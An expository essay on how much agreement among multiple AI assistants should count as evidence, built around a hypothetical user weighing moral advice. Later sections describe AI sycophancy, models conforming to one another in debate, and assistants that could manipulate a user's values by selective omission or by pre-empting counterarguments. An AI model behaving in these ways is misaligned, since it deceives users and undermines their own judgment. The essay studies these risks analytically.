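Liu derives a formula for how often a whole panel will agree on the same wrong answer, which is the failure that no amount of agreement can reveal. Suppose that M models have an average competence of p and that the correlation between their errors is r. Liu assumes that questions vary in difficulty according to a standard bell-like or U-shaped family of curves, the beta distributions. The probability that all M models are wrong is then the product, for j from 0 to M − 1, of

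((1 − p)k + j) / (k + j), where k = 1/r − 1

For the models to be unanimous, they must also all give the same wrong answer. Let s be the probability that a model that is wrong gives the most tempting wrong answer. All M do so with probability sᴹ, so the rate of unanimous error is

sᴹ × P(all M are wrong)

Liu measured p, r and s on seven sets of problems, using a slightly more detailed version of s that allows for several tempting answers. The formula's predictions of the unanimous error rate were off by less than one percentage point on average.

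On an open-ended problem, s can be well below 1, and raising it to the power M then makes unanimous errors rare. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so all the models that are wrong give the same answer. This makes s equal to 1, and raising it to the power M no longer makes unanimous errors any rarer.

Suppose Mara's five assistants each have a competence of 0.6, as before, and their errors have the correlation of 0.47 that Liu found between model families. All five will be right 33% of the time and all five wrong 15.5% of the time. If the question were open-ended and half of all errors went to the most tempting wrong answer, the five would agree on a wrong answer only 0.5% of the time, so a unanimous answer would be right more than 98% of the time. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the assistants agree on it whenever all five are wrong, and a unanimous answer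 is right only 68% of the time. Their unanimous recommendation then has a likelihood ratio of 2.1, which raises Mara's probability that the change would be an improvement from 0.30 to 0.48. Five independent assistants would raise it to 0.76, and a single assistant would raise it to 0.39.

Kohli's data show the same effect on a smaller scale. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but on 22 of these they split between the two wrong answers, and that disagreement would have alerted a user to a problem. If each item had had only one wrong answer, the models would have agreed on all 51 mistakes, and the error rate among unanimous verdicts would have been 15% instead of 9%.

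Mara's question has three possible answers: give strangers more weight, less weight or the same. But few people would advise someone who hardly thinks about a famine to care even less, which in practice leaves "more" and "the same". She could make the question more open by asking each assistant how much a stranger's welfare should count compared with a cousin's. Agreement on a particular figure would be more surprising than agreement on "more", and so stronger evidence, unless the figure was an obvious one such as "half as much" or "equally". The assistants probably wouldn't agree on a figure, judging by how much models differ over trade-offs of this kind.

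### Whether better models converge on reality

Capable models might resemble each other because they are all getting closer to the truth. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a version of this idea called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. As a language model processes a question, it encodes the question in long lists of numbers called representations. The hypothesis is that, as models grow, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the models differ in design and training data. The name refers to Plato's view that the things we perceive are shadows of a more real world.

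Larger models increasingly agree on which items are similar to which, and this finding has held up well. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, call the convergence a robust regularity and confirm that it grows with scale, but they also cite a recent finding that the match between different kinds of data, such as images and text, weakens considerably in very large collections. If the hypothesis were also true of values, it would help Mara a great deal, because the common cause of her assistants' agreement would be the truth, which is the only common cause that does no harm.

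If models converge because they represent reality well, their representations should be most alike on the problems they get right. Usama and Chang (2026) tested this in *Convergence Without Understanding* with 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They compared the representations of 14 models from eight families, using a standard similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. The representations were more alike on problems that most of the models failed (0.897 on average) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). Similarity was also higher when two models were both wrong (0.959) than when both were right (0.897). Two much larger models showed nearly the same gap between easy and hard problems.

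Usama and Chang suggest that hard problems cause models to spread their attention thinly over the whole question, which leaves their representations more uniform. Mathematics was an exception, with similarity of 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones, perhaps because arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. Usama and Chang offered this explanation only after seeing the result. If it is right, whether ethics would follow the same pattern as mathematics depends on whether truths about values fit together, which pluralists deny.

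Networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, scored 0.864 in a separate comparison where trained models scored only 0.612. Much of what the measure detects must therefore come from the design of the networks. The gap of 0.067 between hard and easy problems is small by comparison, so the experiment does not show that similarity is a sign of error. It also undermines the optimistic argument, because a high score does not show that two models have learned the same truths. Usama and Chang also found that representations were similar before a model settles on an answer (0.875) and very different afterwards (0.274). Mara's assistants could encode her description in almost the same way and still process it differently when producing their advice.

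Kim and colleagues' results also pose a problem for the optimistic argument. If accurate models became alike only by approaching the truth, they would share more right answers, but we would not expect their remaining mistakes to become more similar, except where the answer key is wrong.

Even if the hypothesis were entirely true of facts, it might not help with Mara's question. The reality that shapes a language model's training text includes people's opinions about family and strangers. Models that represented this reality perfectly would agree on what people think Mara owes her brother and famine victims. They could all be right about those opinions and still give her bad advice, if most people are wrong or if Mara has her own reasons to live differently.

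## Measuring and increasing independence

If Mara knew how much her five assistants had in common, she could discount their agreement by the right amount. She could also look for advisors that have less in common. Climate scientists have worked on both problems for years, because research institutions build separate climate models but copy parts from one another.

### Climate models with common ancestors

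Scientists are often more confident in a projected change when most climate models agree on it. Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell (2015), in *A Representative Democracy to Reduce Interdependency in a Multi-Model Ensemble*, point out that this agreement is weaker evidence if the models are partly copies of one another. More than a quarter of the models they studied used some version of the same atmosphere component. The copying is sensible, since new components take enormous effort to build and groups tend to copy parts that work.

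In *Climate model genealogy* (2013), Knutti and colleagues found that most models in the then-newest international collection were closely tied to their predecessors, and some also shared ideas and code with other models. Yet the new collection matched observations better than the older ones did. A group of advisors can likewise become more accurate without becoming more independent.

One remedy is to weight models by family, so that ten close relatives don't get ten full votes. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, reconstructed the ancestry of 167 climate models from publications and online documentation. Kuma (2023), presenting the same work, sorted them into 12 main families. With this weighting, a Chinese assistant on Mara's panel that learned its advice from an American one would share that assistant's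 vote.

Choosing one assistant per company is a cruder remedy, and Sanderson and colleagues explain why choosing one climate model per institution fails. It discards distinct models from the same institution and keeps models from different institutions that share much of their code. Weighting models by ancestry avoids both problems but requires good records. For language models, much of the relevant ancestry is in the training data, which companies mostly keep secret.

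Without such records, scientists can compare what the models produce. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, took 24 models' simulations of the climate from 1979 to 1999 and subtracted real observations of 35 quantities, such as precipitation and cloudiness. This gave them maps of each model's errors. They then estimated how many independent models would show as much variety. One of their methods uses the eigenvalues λ of the table of correlations between the maps, which measure how much of the variation each separate pattern of error accounts for:

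(Σλ)² / Σλ²

Like the effective number of advisors, this measure ranges from 1 to the size of the panel. It was about 7.5 for the 24 models, and a second method gave about 9.

Pennell and Reichler removed the average error of all the models before calculating both figures. With that error included, the eigenvalue method gave an effective number of only three to four. This lower figure is closer to what Mara needs, because a mistake that all her assistants share is the one most likely to mislead her. Known relationships between models explained little of the overlap in their errors, since dropping six models that had a close relative in the collection raised the effective number by less than 10%. Even models from unrelated institutions had similar errors.

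The eigenvalue formula also gives higher effective numbers than the variance formula used earlier. If every pair on a panel of n has the same correlation r, it gives n / (1 + (n − 1)r²). Five advisors with a correlation of 0.5 then count as 2.5, compared with 1.67 by the variance formula. Effective numbers from different studies are therefore comparable only if the researchers calculated them the same way.

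Pennell and Reichler's method requires observations. Kuma and colleagues note that two models may produce similar results because they share code or because both represent the climate well, and the results alone don't show which. Comparing the models' errors avoids this problem, but errors in the assistants' advice about how much weight to give strangers can't be calculated, because nobody has measured the right weight.

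### Auditing language models for shared failures

*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar test for hidden dependence between language models, which it calls "behavioral entanglement". The researchers gave 18 models from six families 1,000 multiple-choice questions in biology and psychology. For each pair of models, they estimated each question's difficulty from the other 16 models' failures. They then calculated how often both models would fail if only difficulty linked their failures, and checked whether they failed together more often than that.

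Joint failures on easy questions count most, because two good models should rarely both miss one. Suppose two models each have a 5% chance of missing an easy question and an 80% chance of missing a hard one. If they were independent, both would miss the easy question 0.25% of the time and the hard one 64% of the time. A joint failure, scored as 1, exceeds the expected rate by 0.9975 on the easy question and by 0.36 on the hard one. Kuai and colleagues then multiply each excess by the share of the other models that got the question right. If those shares are 95% and 20%, the joint failure on the easy question counts about 13 times as much. A second measure checks whether the two models chose the same wrong option more often than its popularity with other models would explain.

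Kuai and colleagues found entanglement within model families, especially among Llama models, and across companies, including among GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had three models judge other models' answers to new questions. The more entangled a judge was with a model, the more often it wrongly approved that model's answers, with rank correlations of about 0.5 for both measures. The same estimates predicted mistaken approval in mathematics, with a correlation of about 0.45.

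This is a reason for caution when using one assistant to check another, but part of the link may have a simpler cause. Weak models make more mistakes, so judges have more wrong answers to approve and there are more failures for other models to share. The result in mathematics also depended heavily on giving easy questions extra weight. Without that weighting, the first measure's correlation fell to 0.03.

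Allowing for entanglement hardly improved the judges' combined verdicts. A simple majority of the three judges was right 84.7% of the time. Weighting the judges by their accuracy raised this to 88.1%, and penalizing entanglement as well raised it to 88.2%. With only three judges there was little redundancy to remove. Still, knowing how accurate each judge was seems to have helped far more than knowing which judges were alike, and Mara has neither kind of information.

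She could try to use such results by assuming that assistants are about as independent on moral questions as on factual ones. The link between biology and mathematics mildly supports this assumption. But mistakes in biology probably come mostly from gaps in knowledge or reasoning, whereas a shared leaning in moral advice may come from post-training. Climate scientists have a similar problem. Pennell and Reichler mention studies suggesting that how well a model simulates the present climate is a poor guide to how well it simulates trends.

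One measure of difference requires no answer key. Tieman and Markou also collected their models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through a compression program. If two texts share many patterns, the program can store both in little more space than one. On exams, the pairs whose replies differed most by this measure had about half the excess of shared wrong answers that the most similar pairs had. Differences in meaning were almost no help in predicting this excess, so assistants that express different ideas may still make the same mistakes. Researchers could apply the compression measure to moral advice, but they could not check whether it predicts moral errors.

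### Advisors of different origin

Mara could instead look for advisors that were trained differently. Volkman and Gabriels (2023) propose that people consult several AI mentors from different wisdom traditions. She could also consult a model trained only on text from before 1900, which could not have learned from modern charity appeals or other chatbots. If she also got the advice to give strangers more weight from such a model, fewer common causes could explain the agreement.

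Post-training could weaken this difference in origin, however. If developers used a modern assistant's answers to teach the historical model how to hold a conversation, the model might learn modern advice as well. An assistant trained mainly on Chinese or Arabic text has the same weakness if its developer supplemented that text with answers from American models. Wisdom traditions have also borrowed from one another for centuries.

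A model with different origins may also be less competent, because it may have had less text to learn from, or worse text. But it can still add more evidence than a more competent model whose errors are correlated with the other advisors' errors. In the earlier example based on Liu's figures, the agreement of five assistants with correlated errors, each right 60% of the time, raised Mara's credence to 0.48. If a sixth assistant of the same kind agreed, her credence would rise only to 0.49. If an independent advisor that is right 55% of the time agreed instead, it would rise to 0.53. An independent advisor would need to be right just over 51% of the time to add as much as the sixth assistant.

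Mara can therefore give up a lot of competence for independence, as long as the new advisor is right more than half the time. If its competence were 0.45, its agreement would lower her confidence to 0.43. A model trained on text from 1750 could easily be that unreliable about slavery, and nobody can measure how reliable it would be about family and strangers. Kuma and colleagues describe a related danger in climate science, where weighting models for diversity can give too much influence to outliers and too little to models near the most plausible view.

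### One model in several roles

It would be much cheaper to ask a single model to answer first as a Confucian, then as a Stoic and then as a utilitarian. The answers might well differ, because each prompt tells the model which values to emphasize. But the same model would interpret Mara's description every time, and its picture of each tradition would come from the same training. If it misunderstood her situation, the mistake would probably affect all three answers.

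Some evidence suggests that such prompts change the values a model cites more than how it behaves. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models debate everyday dilemmas and in one version told them to emphasize empathy. The models cited empathy 20–40% more, but the course of the debates hardly changed. The experiment tested only one value, and a prompt to follow a whole tradition might make more difference. Tieman and Markou suggest comparing whole configurations, including a model's instructions and memory. Roles could therefore add some diversity in principle, but their experiment did not vary instructions or memory.

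Assigning roles to one model is probably better for finding considerations than for counting votes. The Confucian might ask what Mara has promised her brother, which the other two would have ignored. But if all three recommended the change, she would have learned mostly about that model's leanings.

### Advice against a shared tendency

Even if all her advisors share a tendency, Mara can ask whether their advice follows it. Suppose each assistant leans towards generosity. It advises 95% of the people for whom giving strangers more weight would be an improvement to do so, and 80% of the people for whom it would not. The likelihood ratio of this advice is 0.95/0.80, or 1.19, so one assistant would raise Mara's probability that the change is an improvement only from 0.30 to 0.34.

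Now suppose the same assistant tells her to keep her priorities as they are. It gives this advice to 5% of the people who should change and 20% of those who should not. The advice is therefore 4 times as probable (0.20/0.05) if the change would not be an improvement, and it would lower her probability that the change would be an improvement to 0.10.

If the assistants share this lean but are otherwise independent, it takes about eight recommendations of generosity to cancel one against it. A four-to-one vote for the change would therefore lower Mara's confidence in it to 0.18, below where she started. When the concern was copying, a four-to-one vote was stronger evidence for the change than a unanimous one. With a shared lean, the dissent counts heavily against the change because the dissenter answered against the lean. How Mara should treat a dissenter depends on whether she thinks copying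 or a shared lean is more likely.

Real assistants have several tendencies that can conflict. Mara's five assistants went against their tendencies to approve of users and to favor inaction, but they may have followed a tendency to favor impartiality over loyalty. It would have been more striking if assistants that usually give loyalty little weight had told her to do more for her cousins.

Researchers could limit how far such a lean might mislead her without knowing any right answers. They could describe many people like Mara to the panel and count how often all five assistants recommend giving strangers more weight. Suppose the change would be an improvement for 30% of these people, which is Mara's own starting estimate, and the panel recommends it to 80%. Then at most 30 of every 80 recommendations can be right, and unanimity can raise her probability no higher than

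0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375

This holds regardless of how competent the assistants are or how their errors are correlated. Mara's figure of 0.76, which assumed independence, could be justified only if the panel were unanimous for at most 39% of these people. The limit applies only if the right answer varies from person to person, rather than being settled for all of them by one moral truth.

### Keeping the answers separate

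Advisors can also lose their independence after training, by seeing one another's answers. Sachdeva and van Nuenen studied this with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all now outdated. They collected dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and kept the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most. Pairs of models chose among five verdicts on who was to blame, and debated for up to four rounds if they disagreed. The researchers told the models to look for the correct verdict and not to change their minds just to reach a consensus.

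In one format, the models answered each round at the same time. They agreed immediately in 53% to 66% of cases, depending on the pair, and by the end of the debate in 83% to 91%. Much of the extra agreement came from one model changing its verdict to match the other's. In debates between GPT-4.1 and Claude, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict 3.1% of the time and Claude 28%. In debates between GPT-4.1 and Gemini, the figures were 0.6% for GPT-4.1 and 41% for Gemini.

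In the other format, the models took turns, so the second received the first one's verdict before answering. GPT-4.1, which had rarely yielded before, now conformed most. It agreed with Claude in the first round nearly 90% of the time when it answered second, but only about 40% when it answered first. The 40% rate is lower than when neither model had the other's verdict.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimate that each earlier vote for a verdict in a round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing that verdict by 9.2. If it would have chosen a verdict 30% of the time on its own, one earlier vote would raise this to about 80%. The multiplier was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03 for Claude, almost no effect. The dilemmas were the same in both orders, so their merits cannot explain why the order mattered so much, though a good argument may also change a model's verdict.

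Agreement on reasons after a debate is not independent confirmation either. When two models began a debate in disagreement and reached consensus, the overlap between the values they cited rose by 30–60%, compared with 6–17% when they failed to agree. Models that conceded often adopted the other side's values too, as Claude and Gemini often did with GPT-4.1's emphasis on personal liberty.

Mara should therefore collect all five answers in separate conversations before she shows any assistant what another recommended. She can still let them argue afterwards, which may expose a mistake. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which apparent agreement among other models led a model to give wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly alone. A single peer arguing for the right answer reduced these errors.

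### Counting the same signal twice

Even if the answers stay separate, people may read too much into their agreement. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) found that many people treat correlated signals as if each were new information, as when several news outlets retell one story. In their main experiment, the median of their measure of this neglect was 0.68 for participants given correlated signals and 0.05 for those given independent ones. Raising the stakes so that participants earned nearly twice as much reduced the median for correlated signals only to 0.65. In a simpler version of the task, however, it was zero, so the neglect seems to be due in large part to complexity.

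In the example based on Liu's figures, neglecting the correlation would leave Mara 76% confident instead of 48%. Talking it over with friends might not help. Sasahara and colleagues also cite experiments in which small groups, like individuals, often treated correlated signals as independent.

People respond to agreement among AI advisors, at least on factual questions. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) recruited 348 people to predict things like whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from one, three or five AI systems that were each right 70% of the time. People were more accurate with a small panel than with a single advisor, but larger panels brought no further gain. People relied too much on the advisors when they largely agreed, and a single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform.

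The effect may be weaker for questions about values. Tsuchiya and Baba cite a study of opinions on social issues which suggests that people see AI as just a search or computation tool and don't take agreement among several agents as a sign of reliability. For those who do, it might help if a product that displays five matching answers added a reminder that the models learned from much of the same text. In the experiments in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, drawing people's attention to the correlation and the independent signals behind it had large effects on their beliefs.

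## Checking the change in values directly

Mara can learn only a limited amount by counting and discounting advisors. She could learn more from evidence that doesn't depend on how many assistants agree. She could compare their influence with a process that people already have reason to trust, or examine how her own values changed.

### Chatbots and deliberative polls

A deliberative poll measures what ordinary citizens think about a policy before and after they study and discuss it. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. Organizers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing materials, and put them in small groups with others who may disagree. The participants also question experts from competing sides before the organizers survey them again.

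Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) use these polls as a standard for chatbots in *DeliberationBench*. They argue in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that an AI system should influence a user's views much as a deliberative poll on the same topic would. People who disagree about a wealth tax can still accept the poll as a fair way to change one's mind about it.

The researchers took 65 policy proposals on 12 topics from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023 with 2,460 participants in total. More than half of the proposals concerned how chatbots should behave, and others concerned taxes, benefits, voting and energy. The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each a topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. About three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with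 the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. The researchers did not ask the models to persuade anyone.

The conversations about policy lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who had them said their views had changed. Individual ratings moved up or down by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 points on the chatbot proposals.

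For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average shift after the AI conversations with the average shift in the original poll. The two were positively associated (p = 0.02 for the political proposals and 0.01 for the chatbot proposals). A p-value of 0.02 means that chance alone would produce an association at least this strong about 2% of the time, but it does not measure how strong the association is. People who had talked about travel showed no such association (p = 0.46 and 0.26), so neither answering the questions twice nor chatting with an AI about something else can explain the result.

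### Six models with similar effects

The six models seemed to influence people in much the same way. Hewitt and colleagues tested for differences between them on each of the 12 topics and found a significant difference only on US emissions targets (p = 0.01), which was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. Even if the models had identical effects, 12 independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low about 11% of the time.

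But failing to find a difference does not prove the models are equal. Only about 43 people discussed any one topic with any one model. If individual changes on the political proposals roughly followed a bell curve centered near zero, an average change of 0.94 in either direction would imply a standard deviation of about 1.2. The measured gap between two models' average effects on one proposal would then have a margin of error of about half a point either way, which is more than half the average person's change. The researchers' test combines the proposals within a topic and may be more sensitive, but it could still miss a considerable difference. To show that the models were equal for practical purposes, the researchers would have to choose the smallest difference that matters and rule out anything larger.

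The encouraging result is the comparison with the polls, because the models' influence could have been unrelated to the effects of deliberation or opposite to them. Dale and colleagues call the similarity between the models encouraging, but it isn't by itself, because all six models would have been just as similar if they had pushed people towards whatever suited AI companies.

Mara knows her five assistants would all move her in the same direction, but she doesn't know whether a different kind of fair process would too. In the example based on Liu's figures, five assistants with correlated errors raised her probability that the change would be an improvement to 0.48, and a sixth raised it only to 0.49. Suppose a group of citizens deliberated about how much weight to give family and strangers, that such groups are right 60% of the time, and that their errors are independent of the assistants'.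 If the group also favored giving strangers more weight, her probability would rise to 0.58.

Participants found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower than the other models on most such measures. Yet the researchers found no reliable difference in how the models changed people's views. So how much Mara enjoys a conversation may be a poor guide to how much it is changing her.

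### Whether the polls are independent of the models

Comparing models with polls has the same weakness as comparing models with each other if the poll results and the models' answers have a common cause. The results of these polls came out before the six models did, so the models may have learned them in pretraining. Researchers could rule this out by running new polls after a model's training has ended.

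That would not remove a more important common cause. The experts who write the briefing materials rely on much the same research and arguments that models learn from. If most expert writing about a tax underestimates its costs, a poll and a chatbot will both make people too favorable to it. A briefing about family and strangers would probably draw on the same philosophers and charities that Mara's assistants learned from.

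Participants in a deliberative poll, unlike someone talking to a chatbot, also hear how a policy would affect the person sitting across the table, and they can press an expert who avoids a question. A group discussing Mara's question might include someone who lives on money from a cousin abroad. So a poll is probably more independent of her five assistants than a sixth assistant would be, though nobody has measured by how much.

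### Opinions that moved apart

The standard deviation of people's ratings rose after the AI conversations, by 0.11 on the political proposals and 0.10 on the chatbot proposals, but fell by 0.13 in the original polls. The polls also narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points, while the AI conversations left it almost unchanged. However, the evidence that AI conversations push people apart is weak, because the rise in standard deviation was not significantly different from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07).

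The spread matters because an average can move in a good direction while many individuals move in a bad one. Suppose ten people discuss a proposal with a chatbot. The six who already liked it raise their ratings by 2 points, and the four who disliked it lower theirs by 1. The average rises by 0.8, as it would if all ten had raised their ratings by 0.8 after a deliberative poll. Comparing averages would not distinguish the two processes, even though the chatbot only made everyone surer of what they already thought.

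Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the difference, since a chatbot is more likely than a political opponent to tell users what they want to hear, but they did not test this explanation. A smaller spread is also not always better, because people in a small group may move closer together just to avoid an argument.

The researchers acknowledge several other limits. Someone has to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and no choice is completely neutral. Deliberative polling comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Polls go out of date, so the researchers left out topics such as immigration. A different random sample of citizens might have changed their minds differently. A chatbot might move people in the right direction with faulty arguments, or do better than a poll by telling people something the poll's participants never heard. For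 these reasons, Dale and colleagues treat a zero or negative correlation as a warning sign and do not want developers to train models to produce a high one.

The experiment gives Mara a good model of how to check advice, but very little evidence about whether to care less about her brother. People can change their minds about a wealth tax because they have learned how it works, without changing what they care about. The experiment also measured opinions only around a single conversation, whereas a value change is lasting.

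### When a change in values is legitimate

Mara has no poll on her own question, but she can look at how her values changed. In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Ammann calls a value change illegitimate if something significantly impedes the person's ability to determine its course and correct it. The value change problem, as Ammann calls it, is how developers can avoid causing illegitimate changes without preventing legitimate ones.

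Ammann illustrates the distinction with two people who come to love jazz. One suspects he is missing something, goes to concerts for several weeks, and gradually learns to appreciate the music. The other joins a cult that uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love jazz. They end up with the same taste, so whatever is wrong with the second change must lie in how it happened. Many cases fall between these two, such as a person who becomes obsessed with jazz because a video app keeps recommending it.

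An AI assistant could cause an illegitimate change without anyone intending it. To be helpful, it has to predict what its user wants, and its predictions will also improve if the user becomes easier to predict. Ammann imagines an assistant that gradually narrows someone's tastes until they always ask for a burger and fries. A commenter objected that most recommendation systems only optimize for the next click, which can make people less predictable. Ammann largely agreed, and attributed the pressure towards predictability partly to the systems' commercial setting.

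Mara's assistants might simplify her values in a similar way. What she owes her brother depends on promises, past favors and his present troubles, while a rule of giving wherever money does the most good is much easier for an assistant to apply. If her new outlook differs from the old one mainly in being simpler, she should check what it leaves out. The new outlook might still be better if some of the complications it drops were excuses.

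Legitimacy differs from moral improvement, because someone can reason freely and carefully towards a worse outlook, and a cult can happen to teach a better one. If improvement means moving closer to what Mara would value on reflection, her control over the process is probably good evidence of improvement. If it means moving closer to a moral truth that holds for everyone, her control matters only to the extent that people who direct their own reflection tend to find that truth.

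The same commenter proposed judging an AI system's influence by what the person would have come to value without it. This would protect people from the worst manipulation, but the commenter admitted that it could also block good changes. Without her assistants, Mara would probably have kept ignoring the famine. Judged by the values she would have had then, the change might look like a loss even if it were an improvement.

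The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why it is hard to separate insight from brainwashing when there is no independent moral truth to check against. If we distrust any method of persuasion that would have worked whatever its message, we would also have to distrust Mara's devotion to her brother, because most people would have loved a different family if they had grown up in one. Persuasion that depends on its content may also mislead. Carlsmith imagines a novel, free of falsehoods and logical errors, that regularly turns its readers into egoists. Altruists who know the novel would do this to them still have to decide whether it would corrupt them or give them insight. Carlsmith thinks we cannot leave such decisions to an imagined wiser version of ourselves.

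Perhaps no check can therefore certify a change as good, but some can expose a bad one. Suppose 90% of improvements and 50% of bad changes would pass a check. If Mara's change passed, her probability that it was an improvement would rise from 0.48 to 0.62. If it failed, her probability would fall to 0.16. A skilled manipulator could get more bad changes through. If 90% of them passed too, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and Mara would learn nothing from the result.

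### Changing the starting values

Mara can check whether the advice depends on her values by writing three versions of her description that differ only in those values. Her income, her brother and the famine stay the same. In one version she strongly favors relatives, in another she treats relatives and strangers alike, and in the third she gives nearly everything to strangers and neglects her brother. She should give each version to each assistant in a separate conversation.

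| Advice if she favors relatives | Advice if she treats both alike | Advice if she favors strangers | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More weight to strangers | More weight to strangers | More weight to strangers | A fixed lean towards generosity |
| No change | No change | No change | A habit of approving of the user |
| More weight to strangers | No change | More weight to relatives | A judgment that both deserve equal weight, or a habit of recommending the middle |
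| More weight to strangers | Either, at random | More weight to relatives | A policy of arguing against the user |

The first two patterns would be a good reason to discount the advice, though an assistant that believed in extreme impartiality could also produce the first. The third is harder to interpret. If one moral truth holds for everyone, good advisors should steer people towards it whichever side they start from. If the standard is what each person would value on reflection, the advice should also depend on why they hold their present values. Mara could therefore vary those reasons too, giving a religious duty to kin in one version and habit in another.

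The last pattern comes from the experiment by Teng and colleagues, in which a persuasive chatbot argued against each participant's rating of an act, or picked a side at random if the rating was at the midpoint. One of the acts was a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. The chatbot would have told someone who thought this outrageous that it was not so bad, and someone who saw little wrong with it that it was bad. So a chatbot can adapt its advice closely to a person's starting values and still be manipulating that person.

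Passing this check therefore rules out only cruder explanations, such as a default applied regardless of the user. A manipulator who studied each user would pass easily. Mara's invented versions of herself would also omit anything she had left out of the original, including a forgotten promise to her brother.

### Hearing the best opposing case

Mara can also check whether the change survives a good argument against it. Few users seem to look for one. Sharma and colleagues found that in conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort value judgments, users almost always asked for a moral verdict and rarely pushed back. The assistant most often judged somebody's character, for example by calling a partner toxic. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but many people who ask for ordinary advice probably don't ask for the other side either.

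She could ask one of her assistants for the strongest case for putting family first. It would be better to hear it from someone who lives by it, such as a cousin who has supported an aging parent for years and can explain what a family loses when its members start comparing one another with strangers. If she gives up her new outlook as soon as she hears this, it was probably only the effect of one persuasive conversation.

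However, if Mara tends to agree with whoever spoke last, the result will depend on which side she hears last. Waiting a few weeks before deciding would reduce this problem, but it is not enough on its own, because the shifts that Teng and colleagues produced were still there after two weeks.

A manipulative assistant can prepare Mara for the opposing case by giving her a weak version that she can easily answer, or by warning her that her relatives will object because they want the money. When her brother does object, he will seem to confirm the warning. Hearing the opposing case is a better check if the advisor has no say in who presents it. Even then, a conviction can survive good arguments because a person is stubborn, and Mara's original indifference to the famine might have survived them too.

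### Reasons that stand without the advisor

If the change is more than deference, Mara should be able to explain it without the assistants. A week after the conversations, she could write down why strangers deserve more weight without looking at the transcripts. She could then ask whether those reasons would convince her in an anonymous letter. If her main reason is that five AI systems agreed, she is still deferring to them.

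Sharma and colleagues point out that deferring to someone else's judgment is neither inherently harmful nor always a sign of harm. Their concern is whether it leads people to judgments that don't fit their own values. Mara might reasonably trust a friend whose kindness she has admired for years, but she has no such history with her assistants.

Her other judgments can also show whether her values changed. If she really gives strangers more weight, this should affect how she thinks about refugees or a homeless neighbor, not just what she says when someone asks about the famine. Teng and colleagues also asked participants how much punishment each act deserved. The chatbot's arguments for leniency made people judge the acts less immoral, but did not significantly change the punishment they favored. The change may have been shallow, or judgments of punishment may just be a separate matter, as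 the researchers suggest, since they had told the chatbot to target immorality.

A skilled manipulator can supply excellent reasons. Language models are very good at writing fluent arguments, and Mara could sincerely repeat one that persuaded her only because it left out her promise to her brother. People also invent reasons for attitudes they acquired in other ways. The check still gives other people reasons they can examine. Her brother can point out that her written reasons overlook what she promised him, whereas he couldn't easily dispute a vague feeling that strangers matter more now.

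### Approving the process in advance

Mara's approval after the change is weak evidence that her values improved, because she would be judging the change by her new values. She could instead use her present values to approve the process beforehand, deciding how many conversations to have, which arguments and facts to consider, and which methods to rule out, such as flattery or invented urgency.

Forethought's tentative norms for AI advice describe a process that many people might accept. The advisor asks questions before giving advice, points out options beyond the two the user has in mind, and suggests taking more time to decide when the stakes are high. If it thinks the user has overlooked an ethical consideration, it says so openly and keeps the point separate from the user's question. When Mara asks how to divide her spare money among her cousins, the assistant might mention the famine,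 make clear that she hadn't asked about it, and return to her question.

The note compares these norms with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in a few invented scenarios. The models often started a detailed analysis without enough context, and rarely questioned how the user was making the decision. This was exploratory work done over a couple of days, so it is only weak evidence of how the models usually behave. If every company adopted such norms, all five assistants might bring up the famine because of them, and the norms would be another common cause of their agreement.

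Advance approval has problems too. A narrow-minded person might approve only of a process that could never change their mind, and a trusting person might approve of anything. The approval also has to be informed. Participants in Teng and colleagues' experiment agreed to talk to a chatbot but didn't know it would try to shift their moral judgments. Similarly, someone who joins a cult may have freely chosen to attend the first few meetings without knowing what they would lead to.

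A manipulator can exploit this by describing the process attractively, or by following it in every visible respect. An assistant can openly label one ethical consideration while quietly choosing which facts to mention. Mara would see that it had followed the rules but would have no way to notice what it left out.

Mara would still have some protection if she could stop or reverse the change, and Ammann counts this control as part of legitimacy. Some worthwhile changes, such as becoming a parent, can't be tried out and then reversed. But she can send a fixed sum to famine relief for six months, keep her existing promises to her brother, and then decide whether to continue. An assistant could still persuade her to approve one small increase after another, so she should write down a limit before she begins and give a copy to someone who has not been talking to the assistants.
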